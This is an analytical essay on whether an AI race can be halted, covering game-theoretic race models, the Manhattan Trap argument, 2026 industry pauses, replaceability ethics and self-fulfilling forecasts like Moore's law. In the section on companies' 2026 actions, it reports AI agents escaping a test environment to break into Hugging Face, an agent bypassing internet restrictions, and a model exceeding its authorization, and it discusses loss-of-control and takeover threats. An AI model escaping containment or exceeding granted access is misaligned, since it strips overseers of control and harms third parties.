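Verification makes cheating less rewarding and better protects the honest side. Suppose a side that cheats on an agreement has a two in three chance of being caught early enough for the other side to join the race. Cheating then yields 5 one time in three and 2 the rest of the time, for an average of 3, the same as in the stag hunt. The honest side gets 2 instead of 0 whenever it catches the cheat in time, for an average of about 1.3. With both changes, restraint becomes the better choice once the other side is 40% likely to hold back, instead of 67%. If the chance of catching a cheat in time is below one in three, however, the game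 is still a prisoner's dilemma.

The difficult part of enforcing an agreement to stop is detecting violations in time. Large data centres are hard to hide, as the proposals to cap computation assume, but finding one does little good if its owner can turn a small lead into a decisive one within weeks.

### How a race erodes safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known mathematical model of an AI race. Several teams compete to build the first AI, which they expect to transform the world. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions take time, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The probability that the winner's AI causes no disaster equals the winner's level of safety. A team scores 1 if it wins without a disaster, 0 if there is a disaster,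 and 1 − *e* if a rival wins without one. Here *e* is enmity, which is 0 if a team doesn't mind who wins and 1 if it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The simplest case has two teams that know each other's capability, with the leader ahead by a gap of *d*. If the leader chooses a safety level of *s*, the other team can overtake it only by dropping below *s* − *d*. Overtaking is then worth at most *s* − *d* to that team, and letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). A little algebra shows that overtaking pays whenever *s* is greater than *d*/*e*. The leader therefore can't afford to be any safer than

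*s* = *d* / *e*,

unless *d* is larger than *e*, in which case it can afford complete safety. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60%. If the teams are exactly level and dislike each other at all, they drop every precaution and disaster is certain. If they don't mind who wins, neither has any reason to take risks.

*Racing to the precipice* finds that more teams and more enmity between them can both increase the danger, especially when success depends more on taking risks than on skill. More surprisingly, information can increase it too, because teams that know they are almost equally capable have a strong reason to neglect safety, while teams that know nothing about each other can't aim to be just slightly more reckless than their rivals. This finding doesn't count against verification, because the harmful information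 is about how capable a rival is, whereas inspectors would report on whether the rival was keeping an agreement.

Armstrong and colleagues' model leaves out agreements to stop, because it doesn't include stopping as an option. Some team always builds the AI, and the teams choose only how carefully to work. Armstrong and colleagues give good reasons to fear a race, but their model isn't evidence that the teams couldn't agree to stop.

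### The Manhattan trap

Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a race to superintelligence defeats its own purpose. In November 2024, a commission that advises the US Congress on China had recommended that the government fund a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. Katzke and Futerman accept the assumptions behind such proposals for the sake of argument and try to show that those same assumptions make racing a mistake.

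The first assumption is that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. For that to be true, it would have to bring a sudden leap in military power, since rivals could keep up with gradual progress, and it would have to overcome their nuclear deterrents. The second is that governments are rational, understand what superintelligence could do, and care above all about their own survival. From these, Katzke and Futerman derive three dangers:

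- **War.** A government that expects a rival to gain the power to disarm it has reason to strike first, perhaps with a cyberattack or a limited raid on data centres and chip factories. The racing country is safe from this only if its rival doesn't understand the stakes, doesn't know about the project, or thinks it can win the race itself. In the last case, victory is far from assured.
- **Loss of control.** An AI that could defeat the armed forces of a superpower could also threaten the country that built it. A sudden leap in ability would leave the least time to learn how to control it, and competition would tempt the developers to skip precautions.
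- **Concentration of power.** Whoever controlled such a system would have enormous power at home too. An American project, carried out quickly and in secret, could destroy the liberal democracy it was supposed to defend.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that informed, rational states would prefer mutual restraint to racing and would race only if they expected others to. They call this a trust dilemma, or stag hunt. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) likewise argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. Taiwan is a likely place for a race to lead to war, because most of the world's advanced chips come from there. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that a race would make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to turn into a war.

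This is a strong reply to anyone who wants to race because superintelligence would be all-powerful. It is hard to believe both that a machine could overwhelm China's armed forces and that its builders need not worry much about controlling it. But the reply doesn't prove that the game is a stag hunt, because that depends on how likely loss of control is, and Katzke and Futerman take no position on that probability. A president who put it at 2%, and who thought China wouldn't dare attack a nuclear power, could accept both their assumptions and still expect to do better by racing alone.

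Their case for verification has also weakened. They expected a superintelligence project to be easy to tell apart from civilian AI and separate from the wider economy, which are the conditions under which arms inspections have worked. But in 2026 the most capable models are commercial products, and their developers use them to help build the next ones. A company might reach superintelligence through its ordinary business, in which case inspectors would have to do more than look for a secret laboratory.

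The argument is also about superintelligence, not AGI. Katzke and Futerman think a country might benefit from AGI mainly by spreading it through its economy, which would make coming first matter less. Two governments could agree never to build superintelligence and still both build AGI.

### What the companies did in 2026

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other leading AI companies, including chief executives and chief scientists, published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier" (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). They wrote that every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow", and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools for controlling the pace of AI development. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee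 Open Letter*, points out that the signers wanted to make a slowdown possible later and did not ask for one now. Fortune (2026) described the wording as careful and slightly vague.

The letter is good evidence that many people in the race would prefer a joint slowdown to an all-out race. But players in both games have that preference, since each gets 4 from mutual restraint and only 2 from mutual racing. Someone in a prisoner's dilemma could sign sincerely and still race after everyone else had stopped.

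Companies' voluntary actions are more informative. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their intended environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused parts of its frontier development, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). According to OpenAI's own account, *Path to Astra* (2026), it stopped one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, wrote that no laboratory had solved the safety problems well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer".

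Anthropic also paused some of its riskier training environments for several weeks, as it announced on 31 August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. By then Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, had compared the industry to a motor race under a yellow flag, when drivers must slow down and may not overtake. He wrote that the frontier seemed "sort of paused", even though the companies had no formal agreement.

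OpenAI slowed down again in September. After an agent in training got around restrictions on its internet access, the company said it would pause other training of its most capable models and any use of them that involved tools, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). It also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after the model didn't reliably stay within what it was authorized to do in internal tests, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

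The longest planned delay came in November, when Anthropic put off pre-training its next model until at least January (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). Pre-training is the first and most expensive stage, in which a model acquires its basic abilities from a huge amount of data. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) puts the delay at six weeks or more and quotes Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, as saying that no safety incident had caused it. He wanted better safeguards first. Dozens of engineers had already moved from improving the models' abilities to working on safety and security, and more than 100 other employees were following them. Anthropic had new shareholders to answer to, having raised $81.3 billion in its first public sale of shares 11 days earlier.

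These pauses refute the most extreme version of the argument, that competition leaves no company free to slow down even briefly. In both games, a player gains nothing by holding back alone. A real company does gain something by pausing, because it would also be harmed if its AI attacked another business, and because customers and regulators may reward caution. A few weeks' delay also sets a company back much less than dropping out would.

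But the pauses are weak evidence of whether a company could stop for good, since a company can pause for six weeks and still finish the year further ahead than it had planned. UA.News reports that Anthropic continued its smaller experiments, which Amodei admitted would make up for some of the lost time. Weeks before the delay, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) had reported a finding that the company was developing its systems twice as fast as a year earlier.

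Governments can hold companies back for longer. According to Fortune, Anthropic had to suspend two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks in 2026 to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials examined what it could do. Those orders restricted the use of finished models, not research on new ones, but they show that the companies obey when the US government insists. A strict enough law would also make restraint the better choice for each company, whatever the other did. If a government took 3 points from any company that raced, a company would score 2 instead of 5 for racing alone, and −1 instead of 2 for racing against a rival.

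So rivalry between American companies is a good reason to expect that they won't stop without help from the government, but not a good reason to think that AGI is unstoppable.

### Amodei changes half his mind

In September Amodei called for a slowdown, which he had described as untenable in January. "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models," he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He gave two reasons. First, he wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. Second, the attack on Hugging Face had convinced him that a more capable group of agents that behaved as badly could do catastrophic damage. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a group might be able to take over the entire internet.

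His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives independent evaluators the same sort of access as its employees, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic promised to do this whatever others did.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would be legally difficult without government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals.
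3. The democracies try to reach an agreement with authoritarian governments, taking seriously how hard it would be to verify.

Amodei's main competitors welcomed the essay. According to Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes*, Sam Altman agreed on the need to "pace the frontier" and said that OpenAI would let in independent evaluators too. Elon Musk wrote, "Dario is right." Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, saw it as the "right path forward" and linked it to his proposal for an industry body that would test new models and might eventually coordinate a slowdown. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto mentions a theory that the essay was marketing ahead of Anthropic's share sale, but he chose to take Amodei at his word.

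Amodei's view of slowing down had changed. In January the most he could imagine was a "slight moderation", in which the democracies denied advanced chips to authoritarian states and used the resulting lead of a few years to build AI more carefully. The two games help explain why his view changed. He now thought losing control was more likely, which lowers the value of winning alone. He could also see that his rivals were worried, which made it more likely that they would hold back if he did. In a stag hunt, either of these changes can be enough to make restraint worthwhile.

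Amodei's view of stopping hadn't changed. The September essay says that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Whether stopping is feasible and whether it is desirable are very different questions. His reasons include that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that people can build it safely. Only the first bears on whether stopping would work, while the other two are reasons for not wanting to stop.

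In January he argued that a halt was infeasible because nobody could enforce it on authoritarian countries. That is in tension with his own plan, which relies on export controls to slow those countries without their consent. If the controls work well enough to give the democracies a lead of several years, they should also limit how fast authoritarian countries could advance if the democracies stopped. He can fairly reply that a lead of a few years allows a slowdown but not a permanent stop.

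Verification doesn't clearly favour slowing over stopping either. An inspector may find it easier to see that a company is doing no large training runs than to judge whether its progress is too fast. But a country would gain more by secretly breaking a complete halt than by slightly exceeding a speed limit, so it would have a stronger reason to cheat under a halt.

Amodei also wrote that if Anthropic came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, "we would stop". He evidently thinks Anthropic is free to stop, whatever the consequences, and doubts only that the rest of the world would follow. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, adds that the rest of the world is partly responding to Anthropic. The company tries to stay near the front so that others will copy its safety practices, but this gives them another reason to race.

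By November Amodei and Altman were both proposing limits on AI, but neither proposed that his company stop developing it. Amodei wanted Congress to pass a law that would include a limit on how fast AI systems improve themselves, arguing that voluntary measures wouldn't bind everyone. A few hours later Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence could become, according to UA.News.

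### Washington and Beijing

President Trump turned down the September appeal. "Whoever wins AI wins," he said, as Alberto reports. Later that month he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel as military and trade talks continue* (2026). Alberto also quotes a hostile reaction from China, where the state-run newspaper Global Times described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to hold the country back with "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies".

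Trump's remark describes the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma. If the winner takes everything, a rival's restraint is a chance to get ahead, and no promise from Beijing would be a good reason to slow down. If Chinese leaders believe he means it, they have the same reason to race. He may have said it to strengthen his negotiating position, and his view of the payoffs could change after a serious accident. In January, Amodei blamed authoritarian countries for making a halt impossible, but one of the plainest refusals to slow down in 2026 came from the White House.

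The model by Armstrong and colleagues also suggests a problem with Amodei's China policy. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he insists that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States, and supports restrictions on selling it advanced chips and chipmaking equipment. In the model, these restrictions widen the leader's gap, *d*, which lets the leader take more precautions. But they may also increase enmity, *e*. If both double, *d*/*e* stays the same and nobody is safer. The Global Times article is what we would expect to see if enmity were rising, but it is weak evidence because one newspaper isn't a government.

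Mowshowitz thinks worry about China is a poor excuse for refusing to take precautions, because the United States is far enough ahead to take them and has other ways to slow China down. If he is right, the United States could slow down considerably on its own without losing the race. Stopping still wouldn't be safe, because any lead eventually runs out.

After President Xi visited the United States in September, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold what the American side called a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with another exchange due by November, according to Axios in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Amodei applauded the reporting channel. Days later, Trump and six technology companies signed a safety accord, but it was voluntary, according to MercoPress in *Trump and six tech companies sign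 a voluntary artificial intelligence safety accord* (2026).

A hotline is useful in either game, because both sides lose if one mistakes an accident for an attack. The channel the two governments agreed on in September lets each tell the other that one of its systems has gone wrong. Restraint also requires a way to check whether the other side is training a bigger system, which the channel doesn't provide.

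## If AGI is coming anyway, what should a believer do?

People convinced that AGI is coming have started companies to hasten it, worked on making it safe, campaigned to slow it down, or decided that nothing they do matters. Each of these choices requires further assumptions, though many of these people talk as if their choice followed from the belief alone.

### The lazy argument

The simplest mistake of this kind is more than two thousand years old. Cicero's *de Fato* (1914), a translation of a dialogue he wrote in 44 BC, gives the example of a sick person wondering whether to call a doctor:

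1. Either it is your fate to recover or it is your fate not to.
2. If it is your fate to recover, you will recover whether or not you call a doctor.
3. If it is your fate not to recover, you won't, whether or not you call a doctor.
4. Therefore calling a doctor is pointless.

Philosophers called this the lazy argument, because anyone who followed it would do nothing all their life. Cicero adds that the argument works just as well if, instead of fate, you assume it has always been true that you will recover.

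Chrysippus, who led the Stoic school in Athens in the third century BC, believed in fate but rejected the argument. He said that fate joins some events together. Even if Laius is fated to father Oedipus, he can't do so without sleeping with his wife, and Milo can't compete at the Olympic games without an opponent. Similarly, a patient may be fated to recover by calling a doctor. The second step of the argument is therefore wrong, because "you will recover" doesn't imply "you would recover whatever you did".

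In the same way, even a perfectly reliable forecast that AGI will arrive in 2035 wouldn't show that it would arrive if all the researchers stopped working on it. The forecast might be right only because the forecaster knew they would keep working. The lazy argument is also no use to people who want AGI sooner, since it implies that helping is as pointless as resisting.

But an AI researcher, unlike Laius, can usually be replaced. Building AGI may require somebody to do the work, but not any particular person. A researcher can accept Chrysippus's argument and still reason that if she doesn't do the work, someone else will.

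### The replacement argument

In "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It" (1975; Polish translation in Glover, 2003), the philosopher Jonathan Glover examines this excuse. His main example is a scientist who takes a job developing chemical weapons. The scientist agrees it would be better if nobody did the work, but says, correctly, that someone else will take the job if he refuses. Glover points out that a hired killer could say the same, and few people would take it seriously from him. But anyone who judges actions mainly by their consequences, as Glover does, will find the excuse hard to answer.

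Glover doesn't think we can answer the scientist by asking what would happen if everyone did the same. The scientist can describe his action more fully, as taking a weapons job that an equally qualified person would otherwise take. If everyone in exactly that position took the job, the weapons programme would be no bigger than if they all refused.

Glover argues more successfully against the idea that a very small effect counts as no effect. He separates all-or-nothing outcomes from outcomes that come in degrees. An extra vote for a candidate who wins by thousands doesn't change the result. But someone who runs an electric heater during a power shortage may lengthen everybody's power cut by a hundredth of a second, and the more people do it, the longer the cuts last.

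To show that harms too small to notice still count, Glover imagines 100 armed bandits raiding a village where 100 people are each eating a bowl of 100 beans. On the first raid, each bandit takes one villager's lunch. A week later the bandits have moral qualms, so each takes a single bean from every bowl. No bandit has noticeably harmed any villager, but the villagers have again lost all 10,000 beans. Glover concludes that each bandit is responsible for his share of the total, which is a whole lunch.

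Barnett and colleagues think people can delay a technology but not prevent it. Even on that view, a researcher's decision can make a difference, because the date AGI arrives can shift by small amounts, although whether it ever exists is all or nothing.

### How much difference does one researcher make?

The careers organisation 80,000 Hours once gave the replacement argument a prominent place in its advice. It reasoned that a surgeon who performs 100 life-saving operations saves fewer than 100 lives if another surgeon would have taken the job. *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (80,000 Hours, 2015) gave the argument less weight, partly because employers often can't find a suitable substitute for a skilled person and leave the post empty. A related 80,000 Hours article, *What does economics tell us about replaceability?*, suggests that a new entrant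 adds perhaps 0.5 to 1 jobs in fields where people particularly want to work, and close to 1 in highly specialised ones.

AI research looks like a specialised field in this sense. Drago mentions a researcher who turned down a billion-dollar offer from Meta, which then reportedly added another $500 million. A company wouldn't offer that much if the next candidate were nearly as good.

A rough calculation shows what this might mean for AGI. Suppose a researcher is deciding whether to join one of the companies trying to build it. Without her, the companies together produce as much as 1,000 researchers of her ability and will need five more years. Assume also that the time they need is inversely proportional to their output.

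If she refuses, the company hires someone 90% as productive as she is, who leaves a similar job at a rival. The rival has an even chance of filling that job with someone from outside the field who is 80% as productive as she is, an average of 0.4 of a researcher. The two jobs then produce the work of 0.9 + 0.4 = 1.3 researchers. If she joins, the substitute stays at the rival, and the two jobs produce the work of 1 + 0.9 = 1.9 researchers. Joining therefore adds 0.6 of a researcher and brings AGI forward by about 1.1 days. The table compares this with the results under other assumptions.

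| What happens if she refuses | What joining adds | How much sooner AGI arrives |
|---|---|---|
| An equally good outsider takes the job | Nothing | No sooner |
| An outsider 90% as good takes the job | 0.1 of a researcher | About 4 hours |
| Someone 90% as good leaves a rival, which may not find a replacement | 0.6 of a researcher | 1.1 days |
| The job stays empty | 1 researcher | 1.8 days |

The replacement argument is strictly true only in the top row.

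Now suppose 200 people face the same choice. If they all join and each adds 0.6 of a researcher, AGI arrives about 195 days sooner. This estimate is probably too low, because the companies would have run short of substitutes if all 200 had refused. If none of the 200 jobs could have been filled, their joining brings AGI forward by about 304 days, even though each person alone moves the date by less than two days. If enough people refused, the delay would be hard to distinguish from prevention, because ten researchers would need 500 years to do what 1,000 can do in five.

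The assumption about speed is generous, because researchers share a limited supply of chips and doubling their number rarely halves the time needed. If doubling the workforce raised the speed by only about 40%, one researcher's effect would be roughly half as large. But a researcher at a leading laboratory may have a larger effect than average. The discussion of *A BOTEC estimating the effects of an AI capabilities project*, a back-of-the-envelope calculation, raises the possibility that frontier research speeds up AGI much more than other capabilities work does.

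### Five responses to the same belief

Changing when AGI arrives by even a day or two could matter. Roughly 170,000 people die every day, so if AGI would quickly cure most diseases, each day of delay would mean many thousands of preventable deaths. On the other hand, suppose AGI might kill everyone and five more years of safety research would lower the chance of that by 10 percentage points. An average day of that research would lower it by about 0.0055 points, which for eight billion people is equivalent to saving about 440,000 lives. These figures are only illustrative, but they show why a believer needs to weigh the benefits and harms of delay before deciding whether to speed AGI up or slow it down.

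It also matters whether some builders are better than others. The table shows what a believer must assume about delay and the builder to justify each of five common responses.

| Response | Assumption about delay | Assumption about the builder |
|---|---|---|
| Hasten AGI | Delay does more harm than good | Those hastening it are no worse than whoever would otherwise build it |
| Build it first and more safely | Any time lost to a faster race matters less than who wins | The winner's identity matters, and this builder is safer |
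| Prepare society | There will be enough time for preparation to help | Preparation will help whoever builds it |
| Delay AGI | Extra time does more good than harm | Delay won't hand the lead to someone much worse |
| Give up | No delay within reach is worth the effort | No influence over the builder is worth the effort |

Barnett and colleagues choose to hasten AGI. They present a choice between hastening full automation and waiting for others to do it, which leaves out slowing it down. Later in the essay they reject that option because automation could bring great wealth and longer lives to billions of people. Drago replies with an estimate Barnett published earlier in 2025, which gives a one in three chance that wages will fall below subsistence level within 20 years and a two in three chance within 100. Barnett can consistently accept that estimate and still favor hastening automation,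 because Mechanize expects people to live on investments, government support or charity instead of wages. But someone who accepted his estimate might well want an extra decade to secure that support while workers still have some bargaining power.

According to *On Inevitability* (Borretti, 2026), executives of AI companies tend to reason that since superintelligence is coming soon, they must build it first and build it right. Borretti is a critic, but Amodei made a similar argument in January. Competing reduces the risk only if a company's safety advantage outweighs the harm it does by intensifying the race. Suppose the chance of disaster is 15% if the safer company wins and 20% if a rival does, and that by competing the safer company raises its chance of winning by 10 percentage points. The overall risk falls by half a point. But if its entry also makes every competitor rush, adding one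 point to the risk whoever wins, the overall risk rises by half a point instead.

An individual employee faces a similar calculation. 80,000 Hours disagreed with the title claim of *Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research*, a post about safety work at AGI companies, and replied that even non-safety roles at the companies could be the best step for some of its readers. If all employees were interchangeable, joining would do no more good than harm, so the case for joining has to depend on what a particular person would do differently from whoever would otherwise have the job, or would learn there and use elsewhere.

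Borretti's harshest criticism is of people who prepare society for superintelligence. He thinks they look for laws and institutions to protect people who have lost all economic value, and never consider that this may be impossible. If it is, he argues, the only solution is to prevent superintelligence. He doesn't prove that such protection is impossible, and he concedes that searching for even an unlikely way to achieve it is probably rational for someone who is certain that superintelligence is coming. His criticism has more force against people who are only fairly confident. Someone who puts the chance at 90% should still consider the other 10%, especially if their plans for the 90% look weak.

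He also makes the best short case for delay, which is that everyone dies someday but nobody takes this as a reason to die today. Still, delay can be harmful. *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage?* suggests that the years before superintelligence may be unusually dangerous, because early AI could make engineered pandemics more likely and great powers might go to war. It also suggests that Chinese companies are more likely to be ahead if superintelligence comes later. If each year of waiting carried an extra 0.2% risk of catastrophe, a ten-year delay would add about two percentage points of risk, so it would be worthwhile only if people used the time to reduce other risks by more than that.

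Giving up is the hardest of the five responses to defend. A believer who gives up has to think that nothing they can do would usefully change when AGI arrives, who builds it or how society copes, which is a much stronger claim than that AGI is coming.

### Is it inconsistent to recruit for the inevitable?

The Mechanize essay ends with a job advertisement that begins, "Want to help accelerate the inevitable?" Drago finds this ironic, because he thinks people who truly believed their cause was inevitable wouldn't need to do anything for it. Karl Marx called proletarian revolution a law of history and then wrote a pamphlet to instigate one. John Calvin taught that God had already decided who would be saved, but he "behaved like he was wrong," Drago writes, and kept preaching to convert people.

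This is the lazy argument again, and Calvin and Marx both had an answer to it. Calvin thought God used preaching to bring the chosen to faith, much as Chrysippus thought the doctor might be part of the patient's fate. Marx wrote in the preface to *Capital* that a society can't skip the stages of its development but can shorten the birth pangs. Barnett and colleagues can answer as Marx did, that people can hasten AGI even if they can't prevent it. People shovel snow in January because they want a clear path then, even though the snow would melt by April anyway.

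But if engineers can bring automation forward by joining Mechanize, they can also delay it by refusing. The company can't consistently tell recruits that their work matters while telling critics that abstaining would change nothing.

The advertisement also fits poorly with the essay's claim that the order of inventions is more or less fixed. As Drago points out, Mechanize is trying to automate jobs fully before anyone has built competitive tools to help people do them. If Mechanize succeeds, it will have changed the order.

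Drago thinks the company needs people to believe AGI is inevitable because talent is so scarce. That may be so, but the belief could still be true even if it helps the company recruit.

### Does inevitability excuse the person who does the work?

Drago calls the outlook "technocalvinism" and says it leaves its believers blameless for what they do. The Mechanize essay doesn't claim this, since the company's founders think they are doing good. But the worry that fate would abolish blame is as old as the lazy argument. Cicero reports that some philosophers rejected fate because it would make all praise and punishment unjust.

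Chrysippus replied by comparing a person to a cylinder. Someone has to push a cylinder to start it moving, but it rolls because of its own shape. Events likewise prompt people to act, but how they respond depends on their character. According to the Roman writer Aulus Gellius in *Noctes Atticae*, Chrysippus had no patience with wrongdoers who took refuge in fate "as if in the asylum of some shrine". Critics could answer that earlier causes had shaped that character too. Cicero reports the later philosopher Carneades's objection that if an unbroken chain of causes fixes everything, nothing is in our power.

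An AI researcher doesn't need to settle that dispute, because the claim that AGI is inevitable is about an outcome, not her actions. John Locke imagined a man who willingly stays in a room, unaware that someone has locked the doors. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt developed the example to argue that people can be responsible for what they do even when they had no alternative, according to the website Information Philosopher. Unlike Locke's man, the researcher does have an alternative. She can refuse to help build AGI, even if someone will inevitably build it.

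She is responsible for different things under different moral theories. Glover holds that an action isn't wrong if it would truly make no difference, according to the summary in Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021). But he thinks people reach that verdict too quickly because they overlook side effects. The weapons scientist could have done useful research that his substitute would never have considered. If he refused on principle, he might make such work a little less respectable among his colleagues. If he took the job planning to work slowly, he would have to deceive people every day, and the habit might spread to the rest of his life. Even so, Glover allows that an obscure scientist with a large family and no other prospects might be right to accept.

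Others hold that it matters who does a wrong, even if someone is going to do it anyway. Glover calls this the Solzhenitsyn principle, after the Russian novelist's statement that lies may come into the world, and even rule it, but not through him. Glover objects that one person's refusal to do wrong may harm other people. He discusses Bernard Williams's example of a traveller who finds soldiers about to shoot twenty captives. If the traveller shoots one captive himself, the other nineteen will go free. Glover thinks that refusing on principle would put the traveller's own integrity above nineteen lives.

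That objection is much weaker against a researcher who turns down a job at an AI company. If her only defence for taking it was that someone just as good would do the work anyway, her refusal leaves nobody else worse off, though she may give up a large salary. But if she expects to make AGI safer than her substitute would, refusing might leave other people worse off. She is then claiming to be hard to replace, so if she takes the job, she is also answerable for any harm that a substitute wouldn't have done.

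Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours, commenting on Kuhn's *Replaceability arguments are overblown*, wrote that people often misuse replaceability (the idea that someone else would do the work anyway) to claim that a harmful career has no net direct impact. If that reasoning is right, it also applies to good careers. An engineer who accepts no blame for lost jobs because someone else would have automated them can't take credit for cures that AI makes possible either, except for bringing them a few days sooner.

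## How can a belief about technology make itself true?

When enough people act on a prediction, they can change whether it comes true. Merton (1948), in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, illustrated this with an invented example of a sound bank rumoured to be insolvent. Depositors who believe the rumour queue to withdraw their money. No bank keeps enough cash to repay everyone at once, so as the queues grow, even depositors who doubt the rumour have a reason to join them, and the bank fails.

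A self-fulfilling prophecy, in Merton's definition, is false at first. Once it has come true, the prophet cites the outcome as proof of having been right from the beginning, and error persists because events seem to confirm it. His account suggests four conditions for calling a belief self-fulfilling:

1. The outcome was not already settled.
2. The belief changed what people did.
3. What they did made the outcome more likely.
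4. People then took the outcome as proof that the belief had been right all along.

Merton's example of a forecast that can't fulfil itself is a prediction of the return of Halley's comet, because nothing people do in response affects the comet's orbit.

Even in the case of banks, it is hard to show that an outcome wasn't already settled. The sociologist Michael Biggs reviewed the historical research in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2011) and found little evidence that runs often made solvent American banks fail. In the Chicago panic of 1932, which he takes to be the setting of Merton's story, the banks that failed were already fundamentally different from those that survived. Runs did force some sound banks to suspend withdrawals for a time, but large depositors, who knew more about the banks' finances, kept their confidence in the solvent ones.

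A belief can also be an excuse for conduct that has another cause. Merton argued that white Americans believed Black children were less intelligent, gave them poor schools for that reason, and then cited the children's results as proof. Biggs suspects that the real motives were hatred and fear. If so, correcting the belief would have changed little. Similarly, an executive who calls AGI inevitable might build it for the money even without that belief.

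The last condition separates a self-fulfilling prophecy from an ordinary convention. British drivers keep left because they expect other drivers to, and this keeps the expectation true. But they know this is why everyone keeps left, and they don't think it proves that left was always the correct side.

### From promises to requirements

The sociology of expectations is the study of how shared beliefs about the future shape technology. Harro van Lente and Arie Rip, two of its leading figures, describe how promises turn into requirements. This is the central claim of van Lente's *Promising technology* (1993), and one of his cases is the worldwide race to develop high-definition television.

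Suppose some chemists promise that a new kind of membrane will make clean water cheap. A funding agency sets money aside for the idea, then asks how much water the membrane will filter. The chemists put a figure in their proposal, and two years later the agency judges them by it. Nobody had to make the membrane when the chemists first talked about it, but now a membrane that misses the figure counts as a failure. After several such rounds, the laboratory sometimes comes close to the original promise.

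In *Knowing Machines*, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie applies similar reasoning to technological trajectories, which are long-lasting patterns such as the steady rise in computer speed. He argues that these patterns, which some economists call natural, persist partly because engineers expect them to.

MacKenzie's main example is the supercomputer. From the mid-1960s to the early 1980s, designers broadly agreed on how fast speeds would rise, typically estimating a tenfold increase every five years. The designer of the ETA10 supercomputer worked backwards from the expected speed. He told MacKenzie he had decided that the machine must be ten times as fast as its predecessor. A microchip expert expected better chips to make it about four times as fast, so the designer used multiple processors to supply the remaining factor of 2.5.

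The forecast also restrained designers. They generally agreed that aiming for a faster machine raised the cost and the risk of failure, and few supercomputers sold for more than $20 million. They therefore aimed for the expected speed rather than the fastest they could imagine. An expectation can slow a technology down if it is lower than what people could have achieved.

People can keep a trend going even if they don't welcome it. MacKenzie notes that managers who dislike new machinery may still buy it because they assume that their competitors will, and that a firm without it will go out of business. People also don't need to be sure of the outcome. Suppose a depositor with $1,000 in a bank thinks there is only a 5% chance that it will fail. Her average loss from staying is $50, so she should join the queue if she values an hour of her time at less than that. Biggs gives this imbalance,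 in which one mistake does more harm than the other, as one reason people act on rumours without waiting for evidence.

### Moore's law

Moore's law is the best-known example of a technological forecast that helped to fulfil itself. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who worked at the chip maker Fairchild and later co-founded Intel, wrote an article about the cheapest way to make microchips. Putting more components on a chip spread the cost of the silicon over more of them, but with too many components, defects ruined a large share of the chips. Moore plotted five data points and found that the number of components giving the lowest cost per component had doubled every year. He predicted that this number would keep doubling every year for ten years and reach 65,000 by 1975. He later called the forecast "a wild extrapolation", according to ASML's *The ongoing evolution of Moore’s Law*.

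Moore's law was quite accurate, but its later reputation for accuracy is partly due to revisions. Ethan Mollick argues in *Establishing Moore's Law* (2006) that people have used the name for a series of different laws. In 1975 Moore changed the doubling time from one year to about two. Writers have since often given it as 18 months, and some apply the law to a chip's performance instead of its number of components. Over ten years, doubling every year multiplies a quantity by 1,024, every 18 months by about 100, and every two years by 32. Anyone who chooses among these versions afterwards has a good chance of finding one that fits.

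Historians disagree about how deliberately Moore used the forecast to push the industry. He said in an interview that he had only wanted to show how to make chips cheaply and was surprised when the article had wider implications. *Driving Semiconductor Innovation* (2020), a history of Moore's law at Fairchild and Intel, argues that he designed it as a tool for driving innovation, selling chips and beating competitors. Both accounts could be true if he recognized the forecast's usefulness only after writing the article.

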